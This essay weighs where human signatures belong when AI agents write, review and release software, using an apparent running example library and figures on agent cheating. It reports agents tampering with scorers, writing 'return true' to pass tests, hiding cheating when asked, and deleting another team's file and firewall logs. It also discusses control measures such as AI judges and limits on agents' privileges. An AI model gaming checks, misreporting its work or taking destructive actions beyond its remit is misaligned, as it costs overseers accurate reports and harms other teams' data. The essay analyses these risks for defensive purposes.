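Agents usually finish with a summary, such as "all 212 tests pass." Reviewers would save the most attention by accepting that summary. Whether they should do so depends on how often agents cut corners and how honestly they report it.

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing test results on cheating by AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still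 using, and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If these rates held in everyday work, a company running 1,000 agent tasks a day would see cheating in about 8 of them with GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

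These rates probably don't hold exactly. Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios in which cheating was possible and tempting, and many routine tasks offer no such shortcut. Each variant also ran only five times, so the 0.8% may reflect a handful of runs. But the differences between models are far too large to be chance, and a company that cares about honest reports should choose its model accordingly. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays a warning that such a model may behave worse when the stakes are higher.

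The cheating rate also differs from the rate of false reports, since an agent could cheat and admit it. Other evidence suggests that many don't. All five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Even 0.8% is too high for a report that replaces a check. It is eight times the 0.1% fault rate that took 3,000 reviews to confirm, and agents are most likely to misreport their work on hard tasks, where reviewers most need accurate reports. But reviewers need to take few of the claims in these reports on trust. The build service can run the 212 tests on a machine that the agent can't alter and sign the result. The agent's report is then useful mainly for information that no other system can supply, such as which assumptions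 the agent made and which approaches failed.

### Proofs and the people who vouch for them

A computer-checked proof offers much more assurance than a test because it covers every possible input. Someone writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. The checker rejects faulty proofs, even if their author was careless or dishonest, so users need to trust only the checker, the specification and the assumptions behind it.

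Formal proof used to take too much labour for most software. The original proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, took around 20 person-years, including work on tools. AI systems can now write long formal proofs, so the labour may soon matter much less. If so, volume stops being a problem for the part of the program that the proof covers. An agent could rewrite that part a thousand times a day, and a proof checker would accept only versions that met the same specification.

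People would still have to judge the specification, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting program must return items in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. An agent that has to produce a proof might find the empty-list solution before the engineer notices the gap.

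The assumptions behind a proof can also fail. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs caused by violated assumptions. Most occurred where the verified code interacted with unverified code, such as the operating system. A person who signs for a proof therefore has to vouch for its assumptions too.

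Some requirements can't be stated exactly. An agent could prove that tablewright converts every accented letter correctly when given the numeric code a spreadsheet uses, but not that it always identifies the right code, because the same bytes can spell a plausible surname in two different codes. Ruth would have to decide what the library should do in such cases, perhaps ask the user, and sign for that decision. She would need to review it only when the specification changed, not each time an agent rewrote the library.

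## Which points should require a human signature

If Ruth signs only for tablewright's specification, an agent can rewrite the library every night without asking her. Some engineers think this is a sensible division of labour. Others want a person to approve every change, and a few companies have stopped reading code altogether.

### A person approves every change

SLSA's two-party review and the Linux kernel's sign-off both require people's involvement at every merge, when mistakes are still easy to fix. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, quotes a further argument from Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. Gill says product managers used to filter requests before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, but "review is the only gate left" now that anyone can have an agent build an idea.

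Reading code also keeps people able to repair it. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) uses "comprehension debt" to mean the gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone still understands. When an agent can't fix a fault, a team with a lot of comprehension debt may not be able to either.

Many companies have already moved away from this position. Kerner reports a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit profits from the belief that people can't keep up with AI-written code. But if the last figure is roughly right, a signature on every change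 would often come from someone who had doubts about it.

### A person approves only what is hard to undo

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries suggest that several agents should have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that high-stakes actions should need a person's approval as well. npm's staged publishing applies much the same idea to releases. The argument for reserving human approval for high-stakes actions is that a mistake somebody can reverse in a minute doesn't justify interrupting anyone.

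Such actions are hard to recognise beforehand. In one of the agencies' examples, a company lets an agent change almost any file so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, along with any evidence of a break-in. The request sounds routine, so a rule that judges requests by their wording would probably let it through, but requiring approval for deleting logs would stop it.

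The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Large software companies were already using them for riskier or more sensitive tasks when that advice was published.

### A person signs specifications, policies and exceptions

In Koch's design, people agree on the requirements, the acceptance criteria and the policy, and the system freezes all of them before it starts checking a change. An agent may propose easier criteria for next time, but it can't apply them to the change being checked. Each exception covers one exact case for a limited period, and the policy can name controls that nobody may waive.

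Osmani gives the best argument for requiring a signature on the plan. Reading a 200-line plan takes far less time than searching 2,000 lines of finished code to discover what the agent decided. Horthy (2026), who heads the coding-tools company HumanLayer, describes his team's process in the talk *Harness Engineering is not Enough*. People first agree on what a feature should do, then on how the parts of the system fit together, and then on the main functions and how they call one another. Small changes still go directly to an agent.

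The OpenAI team that started from an empty repository works in a similar way. Its engineers set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. They may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, until it wrote its preferences as rules that agents now apply in regular clean-ups. This suggests that people can't specify everything in advance and must add rules as they see what goes wrong. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether a code base built this way will stay coherent over several years.

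### People certify reusable building blocks

Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, would move human judgement to the components. A human-certified module repository is a catalogue of software modules that specialists have examined, and agents would have to build from it. Certification has four stages:

1. Software checks the module's dependencies, its provenance and whether the build is reproducible.
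2. Human auditors read the sensitive parts of the code and consider how someone could abuse them.
3. The repository's staff run the module in an isolated environment to see whether it behaves as expected.
4. The repository gives the module an assurance level and publishes it with a machine-readable contract, which lists the inputs it accepts, the outputs it produces and the conditions that must always hold.

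Such a catalogue lets thousands of projects share one careful review. Enyedi cites a finding that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on xz, directly or indirectly. If charguess had been in such a catalogue, Ruth could have relied on an auditor who had read its code. Microsoft already curates a smaller collection, Azure Verified Modules, for setting up cloud services.

Enyedi reports no trial of the idea and lists certifying thousands of modules as an unsolved problem. Enyedi also overstates the benefits by claiming that isolated testing would have kept out the back door in xz. That code activated only in builds for certain Linux packages, so a test that built the library differently could have missed it. Certified parts can still fit together badly. Enyedi hopes that contracts and strict programming languages will catch mistakes in the code that joins them, but neither can show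 whether the finished program does what its users want.

### No human reads the code

StrongDM sells software that controls who may use a company's systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team that three people formed there in July 2025. Its two rules are that code must not be written by hand and that "code must not be reviewed by humans." People write specifications and scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a customer would use the product, and agents do the rest. Engineers call this a software factory, or a "dark" factory when nobody looks at the code.

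The team's agents soon learned to cheat. Some wrote `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing any work. The team therefore often keeps its scenarios outside the code base, and an AI model judges the results. Its main measure is

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed.

The agents built working imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services that StrongDM's software connects to, so that they could run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison (2026) notes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that at $20,000 a month per engineer, the question would be whether the products earn enough to justify the spending. Willison was impressed by the imitations but considered security software the last thing anyone would build from unreviewed AI code.

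Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, gives the strongest defence of a process in which no one reads the code. Reading code never caught every mistake, so such a process only has to let through fewer faults than the old one, much as a self-driving car only has to be safer than a human driver. That is the right comparison, but making it requires a count of faults or break-ins, which McCarthy doesn't give.

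High satisfaction is also weak evidence of security. An AI judge would have given xz an excellent score, because it compressed files correctly for almost all its users. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* adds that an AI builder and an AI inspector may share blind spots, and that customers have no standard for deciding whether a score is good enough.

Horthy's objection comes from HumanLayer's experience. The company stopped reading its code in July 2025. Its agents later hit a problem they couldn't solve, and people had to search through months of unread code while the site was down. Horthy blames training that rewards models for passing tests but doesn't penalize them for making code harder to change. One company's experience with 2025 models is weak evidence about today's models, and he admits that no good benchmark exists for the ability he says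 they lack.

PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* argues that agents make poor design decisions partly because nobody tells them how customers use the product. PostHog sells a service that supplies this information. Agents write about 70% of the company's own pull requests, but people still read or at least skim 80% or more of those.

### The argument for a few well-placed signatures

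The case for compulsory signatures at only some of these points can be set out as an argument:

1. When software does serious harm, someone must be answerable for it.
2. A person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had a real chance to understand it and refuse.
3. Human attention is limited, so people have that chance with only a small share of the decisions behind AI-written software.
4. Compulsory signatures therefore belong where decisions are few, consequential and understandable.

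Seemann argues that someone must be answerable for software even if a process with no human readers produces very few faults. Some of those faults would still do serious harm, and a court can't imprison a language model, so it would turn to whoever signed off on the release. The best reply is that the "someone" can be a company. Under the EU's new liability rules, a manufacturer owes compensation for a defective product whether or not anybody approved it, so not every release needs a person to blame. A person's signature still has another purpose, which is to make sure somebody notices when a release isn't one the team planned.

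The premise about a fair chance to refuse conflicts with common practice. Seemann notes that Denmark's traffic authority approved Tesla's driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the person behind the wheel remains responsible. A ship's captain can also be held responsible for a grounding that happened while they were asleep, but the captain had an earlier chance to prevent it when training the crew and giving the orders for the night. In the same way, an executive who sees none of the merges can fairly be held responsible for a merge policy if they could set its limits, learn its error rate and switch it off. An engineer who can only click "approve" has none of these powers. The Danish driver is in between, able to brake but expected to stay alert for hours with little to do.

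AI tools might also make attention less scarce by preparing the evidence so well that a 40-minute review takes four minutes. The OpenAI team's pull requests averaged roughly 670 lines, and each engineer handled 3.5 a day. At 450 lines an hour, reading them all would have taken each engineer more than five hours a day. A company could pay for that much reading for the software in a pacemaker, so the limit is cost. Better tools will lower the cost, but an approver who reads only the agent's own account is unlikely to refuse. The analysts who sided with their agent 86% of the time were reading honest explanations.

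The hardest objection to this conclusion is that the decisions people can understand may not be the ones that do the damage. Xz's releases were few and consequential, and a person signed even the ones that contained the backdoor. HumanLayer's code presumably decayed through many small changes, none of which would have deserved a signature. Attackers who know where people have to sign will also choose another route. There is no full answer to this objection. Signatures work well against acts that nobody planned but badly against harm hidden inside planned ones. Organisations have to look for that harm with tests, rebuilds and reviews of high-risk code.

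The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a signature prevents more harm than it causes through delay. Whether this is true varies from step to step.

### The criteria applied to each step

The table rates the steps in the tablewright example, including occasional ones. It assumes about ten changes a week and four releases a year.

| Step | Users it reaches | Can somebody undo it? | Number of decisions | What a person may know that a machine doesn't | Known failure a signature might have stopped | Should a person have to sign? |
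|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and plan | None yet | Yes | Ten a week | What users need | None | No, though someone should read plans for large changes |
| Code and tests | None yet | Yes | Hundreds a week | Little | None | No |
| New dependency | Everyone who installs the next release | Until the release | One a month | Whether the project needs it | Perhaps some installations of Claude Mythos 5's package | Yes |
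| Merge of an ordinary change | Everyone who installs the next release | Until the release | Ten a week | Sometimes, what the change is for | Perhaps xz, with a thorough and independent reviewer | Only for high-risk code |
| Change to the approval rules or release workflow | Users of every later release | Yes, but an attacker may use it within minutes | Three a year | Whether the maintainers agreed to it | dforge-mcp | Yes, ideally two people |
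| Custody of keys and publishing rights | Users of every later release | Only for future releases | Two a year | Who the new holder is | Perhaps xz | Yes, ideally two people |
| Build and provenance | Users of that release | Until the release | Four a year | Nothing | None | No |
| SBOM | Users of that release | Yes, with a corrected list | Four a year | Little | None | No, except for judgements that a flaw is harmless |
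| Release to the registry | Thousands of programs | No, because copies remain | Four a year | Whether anyone planned it | TanStack, and probably Red Hat | Yes |
| Payroll company's lock file update | None until deployment | Yes | Dozens a week | Little | None that a day's wait would have missed | No |
| Deployment to the payroll company's servers | All its customers | Usually, unless it destroys data | Several a week | Whether tomorrow is payday | The deletion by Amazon's Kiro agent | Only if nobody could reverse it |
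| Update to customers' computers | Everyone who uses the app | Only with another update | One a week | Whether the company planned it | SolarWinds, if the signer had insisted on an independent rebuild | Yes |

Ordinarily, a person has to sign at five of the twelve steps. The release to the registry has the strongest case because it scores well on every criterion. Merging is the most debatable because the need for a signature depends largely on what the code does. Under Osmani's test, which is useful here, a change can go ahead unread if the check on it is quick, easy to run and hard to fake, and a person should look if a wrong answer would have serious consequences and only a person could catch it.

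### New dependencies

Ruth would need about nine hours to read charguess, so her signature shouldn't mean that she has read it. She can honestly sign that tablewright needs the package, that she looked into who maintains it, and that she considered the alternatives. Doing that work might take half an hour. Updates to packages she has already accepted would go through automated checks and a waiting period instead of needing her signature.

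If adding a package requires a signature but copying its code doesn't, agents and hurried engineers will copy the code, and the software bill of materials (SBOM) will omit it. OpenAI's team found that having Codex rewrite part of a library was sometimes less work than working around the original. The rule should cover copied code too, though this will be hard to enforce.

### Changes to the rules

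Anyone who can change the approval rules can then approve whatever they like. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should not be allowed to change their own privileges, and should pass authority to other agents only with an expiry time and a record of who granted it. People need a similar restriction. Any change to the approval rules should need approval under the existing rules from at least one person besides whoever proposed it.

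Some changes to the rules are hard to see. If the payroll company accepts whatever an AI reviewer approves, replacing the reviewer's model changes the rules even though their text stays the same. Someone should then test the new model and sign again, which is possible only if the vendor tells the company about the replacement.

### Custody of signing keys

Tablewright has no permanent signing key, so custody mostly means controlling the accounts and workflows that can obtain a certificate. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a register of these identities and their permitted roles, and refusing any key not in the register. A person should sign for each entry that allows publishing software and reconfirm it periodically, because old permissions are easy to forget.

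Agents should not be able to access the keys that people use for approval, which in practice means keeping them on a separate device. A project also needs a way to continue if the only keyholder loses the device or falls ill, such as letting any two of three maintainers replace a key.

### Delay to urgent fixes

As AI systems find and repair flaws faster, a fix may be ready at two in the morning, when everyone who could approve it is asleep. It might then wait six hours for a ten-minute approval. If the fix is already in a public repository, attackers can use that time to study it and work out which flaw it repairs.

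Waiting is worthwhile when

chance the release is malicious × chance the approver notices × damage it would do > hours of delay × damage per hour from the unfixed flaw.

Suppose one release in 1,000 is malicious, the approver would notice nine times out of ten, and a malicious release would do $10 million of damage. Approval then prevents $9,000 of damage per release on average, which justifies a six-hour wait if the flaw being fixed costs users less than $1,500 an hour. Most newly found flaws probably cost far less because nobody is exploiting them yet, but one under heavy attack could cost far more.

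Urgent fixes should still require a signature, because attackers would label their releases urgent if that exempted them from approval. An emergency procedure should make it faster to reach an approver, for example by letting any one of several people in different time zones sign. Until someone answers, the payroll company could turn off support for the affected spreadsheet format. Turning it off needs no signature, because anyone can turn it back on.

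Much of the delay in fixing software comes after a fix is released. Enyedi cites measurements showing that attackers were still exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular logging library, in 2025. Its discoverers had disclosed it in 2021, and fixes soon followed. A few hours of approval add little to a delay of years. The payroll company's own one-day wait for new releases could do more harm in an emergency, so the company should waive it when a security body it trusts has confirmed the fix.

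One signature can cover many fixes. If agents find 50 minor flaws in tablewright in a month, Ruth can sign for one release that repairs them all. The first flaw found would wait the longest for its repair, so a serious flaw should still get its own release.

### The burden on volunteers

The signatures in the table would take tablewright's maintainers about eight hours a year, at half an hour for each new dependency, ten minutes for each release and 20 minutes for each change to rules or keys. Reviewing ten changes a week at 40 minutes each would take nearly 350 hours a year.

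Besides taking time, signing requires maintainers to be reachable, and they may fear blame for a mistake in software they give away. Many popular packages have a single maintainer, who can't provide a second signature. Enyedi describes xz as the work of one overburdened volunteer and recommends that several people approve changes to such packages. But xz's maintainer was already under pressure when Jia Tan offered to help, and a rule that forces lone volunteers to find a second signer could push them to accept similar offers from strangers.

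The companies that depend on a package are better placed to supply that person. They could pay a known engineer, or a foundation that employs one, to confirm releases and changes to publishing rights for several small projects. The maintainer should be free to decline, in which case registries could mark the release as having one approver. Each company could then decide whether one approver is enough for software that handles payroll data or only for an internal tool. Banning packages with one approver would punish volunteers for a risk that comes mainly from other people's decision to rely on their work.

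### Dependence on a few certifiers

Certification could relieve volunteers, but someone has to pay the auditors. If certifying a module took an auditor ten working days, 10,000 modules would need about 450 auditors for a year. Checking four new releases of each module every year, at one day per release, would need about 180 more. That is affordable for an industry that would otherwise have thousands of companies examining the same modules separately, or not at all. The estimate depends heavily on the number of releases, which agents are likely to increase.

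The larger worry is the harm a certifier's mistake could do. Microsoft's signature on malicious drivers was dangerous because Windows accepts it everywhere. A certifier that many companies rely on would be just as attractive to attackers, and one that charges module makers has a reason not to fail them. Certification could also delay security fixes. Under Enyedi's proposal, the repository wouldn't certify a module until all its dependencies had their security fixes. After a flaw like Log4Shell, thousands of modules might need new certificates in the same week, and agents restricted to certified versions could have to keep using vulnerable ones.

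Having several competing certifiers would reduce these dangers, particularly if they had to publish their findings so that others could check them. Companies could also require two independent certificates for the most sensitive components. Neither remedy works if all the certifiers use the same AI model for most of the reading.

### When an organisation should sign

A person should sign claims about what that person knows or decided, such as "We planned this release" or "I traced how the program uses this function." An organisation should sign claims about a process that many people run, such as how the payroll company tests its releases or compiles its SBOMs. No single employee can vouch for all of that, and the promise has to outlast any one employee's job. The organisation should also be the one to sign for liability, because it can pay.

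A company can sign software publicly in its own name and still leave the decision to a person. The payroll company, for example, can sign its weekly update this way while keeping an internal record of who confirmed the plan and the rebuild. This protects employees from harassment and lets them share the work on a rota. The arrangement fails when a script adds the company's signature and no particular person could have stopped the release.

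A company that ships unread code should also have to sign in its own name. Stanford Law School observes that software vendors still use the same broad disclaimers as when people reviewed the code, and suggests that a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its scenarios and satisfaction scores. A useful statement would disclose that no person read the code, describe the tests, name the results that would make the company halt releases, and promise to pay if the product does harm. An officer who understood the tests could honestly sign that statement for the company without having read the code.
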